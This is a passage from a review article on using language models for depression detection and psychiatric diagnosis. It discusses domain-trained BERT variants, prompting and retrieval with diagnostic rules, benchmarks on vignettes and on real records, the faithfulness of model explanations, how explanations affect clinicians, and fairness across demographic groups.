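|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 80% |
| ClinicalBERT | Clinical notes | 75% |
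| BioBERT | Biomedical papers | 80% |
| MentalBERT | Mental health forums | 81% |
| RoBERTa | None | 81% |
| MentalRoBERTa | Mental health forums | 81% |
| StressRoBERTa | Posts by people reporting depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder | 82% |

ClinicalBERT found 64% of the stress tweets, compared with 75% for plain BERT, probably because clinicians' notes are written very differently from tweets. Training on mental health text raised scores by at most a point or two on a test set of 839 tweets. These gains may be noise, and *StressRoBERTa* acknowledges that the comparison needs repeated runs.

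*Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers little evidence that models trained on forum posts do better on interviews, even though forum posts and interviews both contain people's own words. It reports an accuracy of 77% on DAIC-WOZ for MentalBERT, which was trained on forum posts, and 70% for ClinicalBERT. The published scores imply a test set of 47 interviews, 14 of them with people in the depressed group, so the gap is three interviews. Labelling nobody as depressed would have matched ClinicalBERT's 70%. On E-DAIC the gap was a single interview.

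Medical training has had mixed effects on LLMs too. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could diagnose patients from 712 psychiatric records. ClinicalGPT-R1, a medical model, identified the right broad category of disorder in 36% of cases, compared with 47% for the general model it was developed from. A larger medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, identified the specific disorder in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size.

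### Restricting a model to symptoms

Another remedy is to make a model base its prediction on recognised symptoms. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, did this with the nine symptoms of the PHQ-9. They wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and collected matching Reddit posts. They removed posts in which the symptom was negated, hypothetical or somebody else's, then trained one classifier per symptom.

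A second model received only the nine symptom scores for each post and predicted whether the user was depressed. The researchers compared it with a version that had a tenth score, learned freely during training, and with a BERT model that was not limited to these scores. The table shows AUROCs after training on a dataset that treated members of a depression forum as depressed and used members of a general question forum as the comparison group. The other two datasets, also from Reddit, used self-reported diagnoses.

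| Model | Same dataset | eRisk | RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Nine scores plus a free one | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Unrestricted BERT | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The nine-score model was the worst of the three on the dataset it was trained on, but usually the best on the others. One exception was eRisk after training on RSDD, where BERT had an AUROC of 0.84 against the nine-score model's 0.80. BERT was unrestricted, so it could learn the usual topics of the two forums, a shortcut that didn't help on other datasets. Adding one free score to the nine was apparently enough to make the shortcut available again.

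This approach adds knowledge of which symptoms matter but not of the full diagnostic rules. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding up symptoms over two weeks, as the PHQ-9 does, and got worse results because many two-week periods contained too few posts. The classifiers also misread everyday language, such as treating "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom. The researchers warn that their models are likely to fail on clinical notes.

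### Putting expert rules in the prompt

LLMs can use diagnostic rules without further training if the prompt contains them. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, tested this on case descriptions from a DSM casebook. When they asked GPT-4o for diagnoses directly, it found 77% of the correct ones, but only 40% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. They then took it through expert decision trees, which separate similar disorders one question at a time. This mainly reduced overdiagnosis, as 65% of the diagnoses it gave were now correct, though it found slightly fewer of the correct ones (71%).

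GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models need less of this help. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested four models on 106 cases from the casebook, which have 163 correct diagnoses in total. It also tested a self-check, in which the model reviewed its diagnoses in pairs and decided whether the patient needed both.

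| Model | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Correct after self-check | Wrong after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 | 133 | 121 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 | 108 | 120 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 127 | 86 | 121 | 67 |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | 135 | 48 | 126 | 40 |

Without decision trees, about three-quarters of o3-pro's diagnoses were correct. The two papers may not have used exactly the same cases and scoring, but GPT-4o's overdiagnosis seems to have been largely specific to that model. The self-check helped the weaker models most. For o3-pro, it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones.

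Adding definitions to a prompt can also reduce accuracy. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, had ten LLMs rate 100 symptoms from transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews. Expert definitions raised the accuracy of the two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, from 70% to 72%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 62%, and the average for all ten fell from 63% to 61%. These changes are small and come from only three interviews. In the LlaMADRS study of psychiatric inpatients, by contrast, definitions of each score clearly reduced errors.

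The *Dep-LLM* system gives an LLM a clinical structure instead of definitions. The model extracts what the person said about family, work, mental state and medical history, writes a summary, and assesses the evidence for and against depression under each heading. The system then gives more weight to explanations that the model generated with less uncertainty about each next word.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, found 11 of the 14 depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ and wrongly flagged 11 others. With the full system, it found 10 and wrongly flagged 3. Without the weighting, the system wrongly flagged 10, so the clinical headings alone achieved little. Lyu and colleagues picked Gemma 3 as the best of 21 models on these same interviews, so the result looks better than it would on new ones. GPT-5.5 found 12 of the 14 but wrongly flagged 12 others,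 which made it much less accurate than the full system. A clinic mainly worried about missing cases might still prefer it.

### Looking up reference material

With retrieval, developers don't have to choose the rules in advance. The software stores passages from a manual as embeddings, finds those closest in meaning to the patient's text and adds them to the prompt. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a tool that searches a database of disorders and symptoms drawn from the DSM. *Decoding the mind* (Cremaschi, Ditolve and colleagues, 2025) uses the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

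Retrieval is probably most useful for rare disorders, exact thresholds and local guidelines, which a model is less likely to have learned well. But the search can miss relevant passages. The man with the loose jeans talks mostly about depression, so a search might return only passages on depression and leave out the rule about mania.

A system could search the patient's own records in addition to a manual. This is the only remedy discussed here that can add facts about the patient, such as last month's thyroid result, but it would also bring in earlier clinicians' suspicions.

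### Tests on tidy cases

Much of the evidence on LLMs comes from vignettes, short case descriptions written for teaching or testing. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Thirteen used vignettes or other simulated cases, 14 used existing patient data, and only 2 followed patients forward in time. According to another review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, even GPT-3.5 did well on vignettes.

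Vignettes are easier to diagnose than real cases because the author has usually included the facts needed for the diagnosis. They also provide very little evidence about false alarms in healthy people, which matters because most people screened would not have the disorder. Only one of the 106 casebook vignettes described someone with no diagnosis, and all four models gave that person at least one diagnosis.

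*MentalBench* (2026) deliberately leaves facts out of some cases, which helps to distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from gaps in the case information. Its developers worked with experts to turn the DSM rules for 23 disorders into a structured database, then had three LLMs write 24,750 cases from it. Some are complete summaries, while others are patients' partial accounts in everyday language. Further cases involve two disorders with overlapping symptoms and either include or omit the fact that would decide between them.

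The leading models did well on the complete summaries, so they had learned most of the rules. All the models did worse on the partial accounts, partly because information was missing. These accounts are written to fall short of the diagnostic threshold, but the benchmark still requires one diagnosis. A clinician would usually ask another question instead of choosing.

Commercial models often named only one disorder when the deciding fact was missing and the correct answer was to name both. Open models often kept a disorder that they should have ruled out because the deciding fact was present. All the models did much better on cases that included the fact once the prompt stated that only one answer was correct. This suggests that they could often identify the best-fitting disorder but were poor at deciding how many to name, although the hint also made the task easier.

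Some errors did look like failures to apply rules. Models often mistook persistent depressive disorder, which in adults requires at least two years of symptoms, for major depression. MentaLLaMA, a model fine-tuned on social media data, did badly overall. *MentalBench* partly attributes this to the data, but MentaLLaMA is also based on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the cause is unclear. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

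### Tests on real records

*MentalSeek-Dx* tested 18 models on 712 records from real patients. Psychiatrists assigned the reference diagnoses, and the models had to choose a category and a specific disorder from a list of 76 disorders in 16 categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model on specific disorders, chose the right category for 81% of patients but the right disorder for only 60%. No model scored above 45% on mood disorders, which include depression.

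Twelve psychiatrists examined 360 of the errors. The most common kinds were faulty inference (25%), failure to identify a condition (22%) and overlooked symptoms (21%). Since the records contained enough information for psychiatrists to agree on a diagnosis, better models should be able to avoid many of these errors.

Training a model on the steps of a diagnosis helped it identify many more disorders. Sun, Yang and colleagues started with a general 14-billion-parameter model, which identified 30% of the disorders. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 other cases raised this to 47%. Training it to categorise the symptoms, list possible disorders and compare them raised it to 64%, and rewarding correct steps raised it to 70%. An older LLM had labelled the training cases and rewritten them to fit the diagnostic criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning to match textbook descriptions.

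GPT-4, an older model, did better than Claude on a much larger set of records. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres, with the named diagnoses removed. Its answer exactly matched the discharge diagnosis in 71.7% of cases.

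The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference. Three broad groups (mood disorders, schizophrenia and related disorders, and neurotic disorders such as anxiety) made up 82% of the inpatients, while the smaller study balanced common and rare disorders. Accuracy on real records can therefore look high or low depending on which patients researchers include. Both studies also left out unclear cases, and the smaller one excluded anyone with more than one disorder.

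GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly between the six centres, but all six were psychiatric hospitals in one country that recorded examinations in a standard format, so accuracy could still depend on local practice. Extraction programs appeared to lose accuracy when moved between London and New York, so a general practice with its own abbreviations would be a harder test.

GPT-4 also worked from a psychiatrist's interview with every patient, so its accuracy, like accuracy on other clinical notes, is weaker evidence that it could find a disorder nobody had suspected.

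### Information that the text leaves out

The simulated interviews help show how much missing information matters. Lenz and colleagues compared the LLMs, which had only transcripts, with 108 mostly early-career clinicians who watched the full videos. A panel of three experts set the reference ratings. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 72%, slightly above the clinicians' average of 68%.

Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted affect (reduced emotional expression), depend on observation. GPT-5.1 rated them "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases across the three interviews, whereas that was never the clinicians' most common rating. Excluding the nine symptoms raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 81% to 85% for depression, from 76% to 81% for mania and from 60% to 66% for schizophrenia. A system that also processed video might be able to assess some of these symptoms.

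GPT-5.1 did not always use "not assessable" well, though it is a sensible answer when evidence is missing. It gave this answer for 28 symptoms that the experts had judged absent. It also rated 33 symptoms as present or absent when the experts thought the interview had too little evidence to decide. The clinicians' most common rating was wrong in this second way 44 times, even though they had the video.

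## Opacity: when the reasons for a result cannot be checked

A system is opaque when the people who use it or are affected by it cannot find out why it gave a result, even if it applies the DSM well. For example, screening software might give a woman a 67% probability of depression after an appointment. Her doctor would want to know whether the figure comes from what she said about her sleep or from the antidepressant she mentioned, since the antidepressant shows only that another clinician has already treated her for something.

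### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

*How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep the system secret, the people dealing with it may lack technical training, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow.

| Source | Clinician | Patient | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
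| Secrecy | Did the company test it on patients like mine? | Which of my records did it read? | What did the training labels measure? |
| Lack of training | Do two in three patients with a score of 67% have depression? | Does a flag mean that I am ill? | Was the company's test a fair one? |
| Complexity | Which of her words produced the flag? | Would the result have changed if I hadn't mentioned my tablets? | Does the model use the same shortcut for thousands of patients? |

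Disclosure would resolve the questions about secrecy, and training or plain language would resolve many of those in the second row, but neither would make the model less complex. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, for example, but reading its 70 billion parameters would not show why it gave a patient a high score.

Simple models can be opaque too if their owners keep them secret. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet three published rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. If typing errors affect 1% of the inputs, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the formula can't check whether an error changed the score.

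### Three explanations of one sentence

Suppose the woman said, "I still take sertraline, but I'm awake by four and nothing feels worth doing." The clinic flags anyone at 50% or above.

In a logistic regression, the weights, or coefficients, are the explanation for the result. Suppose the model starts from −1.9 and adds 1.5 for "sertraline", 0.6 for "awake" and 0.5 for "nothing". The total is 0.7, which converts to a probability of 67%. A doctor can work out exactly what the probability would be without any one of those words.

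| Words deleted | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 67% |
| "sertraline" | −0.8 | 31% |
| "awake" | 0.1 | 52% |
| "nothing" | 0.2 | 55% |
| "awake" and "nothing" | −0.4 | 40% |

The prescription, "sertraline", matters most. She would not have been flagged without it, but deleting either of the other words alone leaves the flag in place. The weights don't show why "sertraline" counts for so much. To find out, somebody would have to look at the training data, where perhaps most people with the depression label were already in treatment.

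A fine-tuned transformer has no single weight for each word, so researchers estimate one. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model to the transformer's behaviour around one input. LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, records the transformer's probability for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each word's average effect when added to different combinations of the other words. The resulting approximations, called word attributions, might be +0.30 for "sertraline" and +0.10 for "nothing".

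The attribution can be checked by deleting "sertraline" and running the transformer again. If the probability barely changes, the attribution was misleading. But deleting a word can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Without "nothing", the sentence ends in "feels worth doing", so a lower score might reflect the new positive phrase as well as the lost evidence. Deleting the whole clause would be a fairer test.

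Attributions also leave out how the model uses a word. In Rudin's example, the areas highlighted for an image classifier looked essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Similarly, highlighting "sertraline" doesn't show whether the model treats the drug as a sign of current illness or a past episode.

An LLM can write its reasons in ordinary language, such as "Early waking and loss of interest suggest depression." Of the three explanations, this one sounds most like a clinician's, but the LLM generates it in the same way as any other text. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses an established distinction between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to a reader) and faithfulness (how well it reflects the model's reasoning).

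*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation: unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence the answer, and incomplete ones, which omit something that did. If the LLM would have given the woman a low score without the word "sertraline", and its rationale doesn't mention that word, the rationale is incomplete even if it sounds sensible to a psychiatrist.

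### Removing the evidence an LLM cites

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness in two ways. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the passages it cites should change the prediction more than deleting random passages, and keeping only the cited passages should change it less than keeping only random ones.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) describes such a test on forecasts about clinical trials, including whether a trial would be completed. For 37% of trial protocols, the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave exactly the same probability after the researchers removed the evidence it had cited. LLMs often give round figures, which could hide small shifts, and the rest of a protocol may contain similar evidence. Still, a reader who checked only the cited passages would often have learned little about what determined the forecast.

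The same paper tested a linear model that works on recognisable concepts extracted from a neural network. Deleting the passages it cited changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones. The change went in the expected direction for 79% of protocols in forecasts of completion and 76% in forecasts of sample size, only slightly better than the 68–74% for the LLMs.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six LLMs, most of them fairly small, on 150 questions from a medical exam. Each model answered each question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removing a symptom changed it only 19.2% of the time, which is discouraging for psychiatry, where explanations consist largely of symptoms.

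The test can miss concepts that affect the result, because it counts a concept as unused unless the answer changes. In the logistic regression above, deleting "awake" lowers the probability from 67% to 52%, but the flag stays, so the test would record no effect. Similarly, a patient with seven symptoms would often keep the same diagnosis after any one of them was removed, and the test would then count that symptom as unused.

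Random variation could have the opposite effect, because some answers might have changed in the removal test even if nothing had been removed. When the researchers repeated unaltered questions, the models answered consistently 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Random variation could also explain why cited concepts seemed to matter more for wrong answers (40%) than for right ones (21%). Answers are probably less stable on questions the models get wrong, so almost any edit may change them. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them.

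The best evidence in favour of LLM rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if an LLM diagnoses a patient with heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

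The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The two cases in most pairs were short lists of facts that differed in at most two details. Five other LLMs acted as observers and predicted the model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

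(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that LLMs have some access to how they reach their answers.

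However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

These results are compatible with the removal tests, because an explanation can be informative on average even if several of the facts it cites made no difference. But none of the three studies used psychiatric interviews. A half-hour conversation contains far more than a short list of facts, so a rationale could more easily omit something important.

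A clinic could run its own version of the test on old transcripts. It would delete the quotations that the LLM cites and record how the score changes, then restore them and delete text the LLM tends not to cite, such as names of medicines and the interviewer's questions. A large drop only in the second case would suggest that the score depends on an earlier diagnosis, even though the rationale describes symptoms.

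Luo uses this idea to make explanations more faithful. The software removes any text the explanation did not cite and runs the model again, so the removed text can no longer influence the answer. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets. In the woman's sentence, it would remove "sertraline" and leave her symptoms. It could also remove useful context, such as a remark that she works night shifts and has always been awake at four.

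### A readable formula with an opaque first step

Another approach is to have the LLM score the interview and a simpler model make the prediction. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used Llama 3.1 to read 186 interviews from DAIC-WOZ and answer 23 questions about each on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the symptoms in the PHQ-8, five covered language, such as how negative the person's tone was, and ten covered distorted ways of thinking, such as expecting disaster without good reason. A linear regression then predicted the person's PHQ-8 total from a weighted sum of the scores.

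The researchers fitted the regression on 140 people. On the other 46, its average error was 2.91 points out of 24. They then applied it without refitting to 86 interviews from E-DAIC, where the average error was 2.86 points overall and 3.07 on the 56 interviews that earlier studies had used. The 3.07-point error is lower than the 3.3 points of the SIGMA system described earlier, although Lee and colleagues had corrected the automatic transcripts by hand.

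Splitting up the task seemed to improve accuracy as well as readability. When the researchers asked the same LLM for one overall severity rating and fitted a regression to that, the error was 3.51 on the 46 people and 3.87 on the 86. The 23 questions gave an error of 2.91 on the 46 people, but rewording them raised it to 3.22, so the advantage depends partly on the wording. The PHQ-8 questions alone gave an error of 2.97, so the other 15 contributed very little for this group.

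The regression is transparent. If a patient's sleep score is 8, a clinician can calculate how much it added to the estimate. But the clinician can't check how the LLM arrived at 8, because the LLM was instructed to return only the score, without a supporting quotation. The transcripts also included questions from Ellie, the virtual interviewer, so the LLM could have taken the interviewer shortcut, basing a score on her questions instead of the patient's answers. In the regression, this could appear as a high score for low mood.

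Lee and colleagues checked some of the scores. Seven of the eight symptom scores correlated with people's own answers to the matching PHQ-8 items. The exception was slowed or restless movement, which is hard to judge from text. The LLM scored self-focused language as 8 for 137 of the 140 people in the training set, so this score barely distinguished between them. The researchers had no reference measure for the ten kinds of distorted thinking, so nobody has validated a score such as "catastrophising: 7", even though its label is clear to a clinician.

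Even the regression's individual weights are hard to interpret, because many of the 23 scores overlap. People with low mood, for example, usually also speak negatively. Lee and colleagues instead ranked the scores by their correlation with the predicted total. Low mood came first (0.89), and a tendency to dwell on the negative came fifth (0.82). But a score can correlate strongly with the prediction even if its weight is zero, because it overlaps with scores that do have weight. The ranking therefore shows what people with high estimates have in common, but explaining how the formula produced a particular estimate requires the weights.

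Asking the LLM for a quotation with each score would make the first step easier to check. A clinician could see whether the quoted passage concerns the patient's sleep, and a researcher could delete the passage, have the LLM score the text again, and see whether the score of 8 fell.

### Readable models or tested ones

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough for people to follow, rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation cannot always match the black box, because if it did, the clinic could use the explanation alone. If it matches for 90% of patients, it is wrong for one in ten, and the clinician doesn't know which patients those are.

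An explanation may also match a model's outputs but misidentify the reasons for them. Suppose a black box flags patients who have a prescription for sleeping tablets. Since most of those patients also complain of insomnia, a separate explanatory model could attribute the flags to poor sleep and predict nearly all of them correctly. The doctor would then wrongly conclude that the software had flagged patients because of a symptom rather than a prescription.

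Rudin's argument about outside information fits psychiatry well. If the doctor knows that the woman takes sertraline for panic disorder, the doctor can subtract 1.5 from the logistic regression's total and get a probability of 31%. The doctor could not correct a black box's result this way, because she wouldn't know how much the drug had contributed to it.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of previous admissions. The claim is less certain for transcripts and notes, which don't come in that form. Lee and colleagues' results support it, as does the small performance gap between word counts and an LLM in the primary care recordings, but each comparison used only one LLM.

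The main reply to Rudin is that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, although nobody is sure how it works. Doctors have also relied on convincing theories that proved wrong. For many years, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because this seemed certain to prevent recurrence, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, a clinic that chooses a readable model over a more accurate one may miss more patients who need help.

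Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers can both test a model thoroughly and explain it. Explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, because medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, partly because they need to know how it can go wrong.

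The comparison with drugs is also weak in this field because a good drug trial measures how patients fare, whereas high accuracy against diagnosis codes can hide a problem that an explanation might reveal. A clinic could still reasonably prefer an opaque model if it found more of the missed cases in a test that used independent interviews.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

Another objection is that explanations may give false reassurance. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they were shown nothing. This also counts against Rudin's position, because an interpretable model offers a visible formula.

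According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors think explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge its result for one patient, because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues think this problem applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. A blood glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, and a clinician can consider whether it should affect the result. The same is true of a patient's remark about sleep. But poor sleep is a believable reason for flagging almost anyone, so an explanation that cites it will seldom look wrong.

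The most relevant experiment is reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Most cases included a recommendation presented as the output of a machine learning model, but the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

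Without a recommendation, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with one.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a statement that the model used diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

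Wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices worse, and none of the explanations clearly prevented this. Clinicians scored lowest when the explanation gave four features of the patient's history, the format closest to a word attribution. This was the only one of the four kinds of explanation with a score significantly below the score without a recommendation. However, the confidence intervals for the four kinds overlap a great deal, so the experiment doesn't establish that this explanation did more harm than giving no explanation.

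The clinicians seemed largely unaware of the effect. Their average confidence was 3.62 out of 5 with wrong recommendations and 3.67 without any.

Distrusting the software in general did not help either. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning followed only 5% of the recommendations, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. But the more familiar clinicians scored slightly lower, probably because two-thirds of the recommendations were right.

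The experiment concerned treatment rather than screening, and the clinicians answered an online survey. The explanations did not come from a real model, so they could not show that a model had relied on a bad reason.

In a later randomised survey across 13 US states, researchers gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnoses from deliberately biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some image explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased models seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not help them recover. To correct the mistake, clinicians had to know that the highlighted area was irrelevant and be willing to overrule the model.

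*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more optimistically that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. That may be true of some formats. Both experiments used brief explanations, and neither tested an LLM that quotes the patient. A quotation is easier to check because the clinician can find it in the transcript and see, for example, that "I don't sleep" was about a noisy neighbour. But the quotation wouldn't show whether the score depended mainly on something the LLM had not quoted.

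Explanations also do little for patients the software misses if the clinic reads them only for flagged patients. To notice a missed case, someone would have to review a sample of unflagged transcripts.

Ghassemi suggests using explanations mainly for auditing. A doctor who sees a flag explained by one sensible sentence about early waking has little reason to doubt it. But an auditor who deletes the names of medicines from 5,000 transcripts might find that half of the flags disappear because they depended on those names.

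## Bias in samples, language, labels and clinical notes

An audit of thousands of transcripts can also show whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of patients than others. Such bias can come from who is in the training data, how people express distress, whom clinicians diagnose and what they write down.

Suppose a man with depression tells his doctor that he is drinking more and shouting at his children. A model trained on few depressed men may have had no similar case in its training data. A model that relies on sad words will give him a low score because he uses none. If doctors usually recorded men like him as having an alcohol problem, a model trained on their codes will do the same. And if his own doctor wrote down only the drinking, software that processes the notes cannot find the rest.

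*A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of difference between groups. Some are biological differences in risk, which are not bias and which a model should preserve. Others come from the care people receive, such as how often they see a doctor, and researchers should reduce their influence where they can. The rest are measurement errors, such as overdiagnosis in one group, and need correcting. In a health record, all three appear as one group having more diagnoses than another.

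### Equal sensitivity and equal predictive value

A system has equal sensitivity if it catches the same share of people with the condition in each group. This protects people who need help and might be missed. The system has equal positive predictive value if a flag is equally likely to be right in each group. This protects people from a greater risk of needless assessments or misleading entries in their records because of their group.

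These two aims can conflict when a condition is more common in one group. Suppose a system has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 20% of group A and 10% of group B have depression.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 225 |
| Positive predictive value | 43% | 25% |

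The system detects depression equally well in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B because that group has more people without depression who could be flagged by mistake.

The clinic could use a stricter threshold for group B. If it then caught 60 of the 100 people with depression and wrongly flagged 80 others, the predictive value would rise to 43%, but sensitivity would fall to 60%. To match group A on both measures, the system could wrongly flag only 100 of the 900 healthy people in group B, a specificity of 89%. It would therefore have to recognise healthy people better in group B than in group A. When a condition is more common in one group, no system that raises false alarms can have the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive value in both.

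Equal sensitivity seems the better priority when a flag leads only to a conversation with a clinician. Predictive value matters more if a flag has serious consequences, such as a report to an employer. Both calculations also assume the clinic knows how common depression really is. If the 10% in group B came from diagnosis codes, and doctors often missed depression in that group, some of the 225 false alarms would be real cases.

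### Too few people to learn from

DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with a virtual character, is too small to measure bias well. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) counted 23 women and 19 men with depression. Nine of the participants with depression were African American and three were Hispanic, so misclassifying one of those three in a single test lowers the group's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The labels may also contain errors. In the full collection, 57 people scored 10 or more, but the researchers counted only 42 with depression, and they excluded too few people from the gender analysis (three) to explain the difference.

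Junias and colleagues compared MentalRoBERTa, an embedding-based model they fine-tuned on the interviews, with an LLM, GPT-4o-mini. Before any correction, MentalRoBERTa identified 53% of the women with depression and 39% of the men. It identified 71% of the White participants with depression, 46% of the African American participants and none of the Hispanic participants.

Researchers can try to correct such gaps before training by rebalancing the data or giving some examples more weight, or after training by recalibrating the probabilities or changing the thresholds. During training, they can change the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Junias and colleagues tried two such changes. A worst-group loss counts only the error in whichever group the model currently handles worst. A gap penalty adds to the loss when the error is larger in one group than in another. For gender,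 they also rebalanced the data by drawing 19 people from each combination of gender and depression status.

The table shows the results by gender. The specificities are calculated from the published figures. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Sensitivity, men / women | Specificity, men / women | Balanced accuracy, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39% / 53% | 95% / 92% | 67% / 73% |
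| Worst-group loss | 73% / 82% | 68% / 65% | 70% / 73% |
| Gap penalty | 77% / 81% | 35% / 37% | 56% / 59% |

The worst-group loss narrowed the gap in sensitivity from 14 points to 8 without lowering balanced accuracy. But it produced many more false alarms, which the published precision only partly reflects. Precision for men rose from 61% to 69%, apparently because half of the men in the rebalanced sample had depression. In the original sample, where 19 of 101 men had depression, the corrected model's precision for men would be about 35%. Some of the extra flags probably come from the rebalancing, since a model trained on examples in which half of the people have depression will predict it more often.

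The gap penalty worsened performance much more. When the researchers applied it to race, the model flagged about 85% of the people without depression. Sensitivity was between 98% and 100% in all three groups, but this is weak evidence of fairness because a model that flags everyone has equal sensitivity in every group.

With the worst-group loss, balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 78% for Hispanic participants and fell from 75% to 65% for White participants. The gain for Hispanic participants is based on three people with depression, so it may not hold in a larger sample.

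GPT-4o-mini did better without any fine-tuning. When the prompt included one labelled interview as an example, it identified 81% of the women with depression and 74% of the men, with a balanced accuracy of 79% for women and 69% for men. The researchers then added a list of language cues and an instruction to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. With this prompt, the model still identified 81% of the women with depression, and 78% of the men. Balanced accuracy fell by two points for women and rose by one for men.

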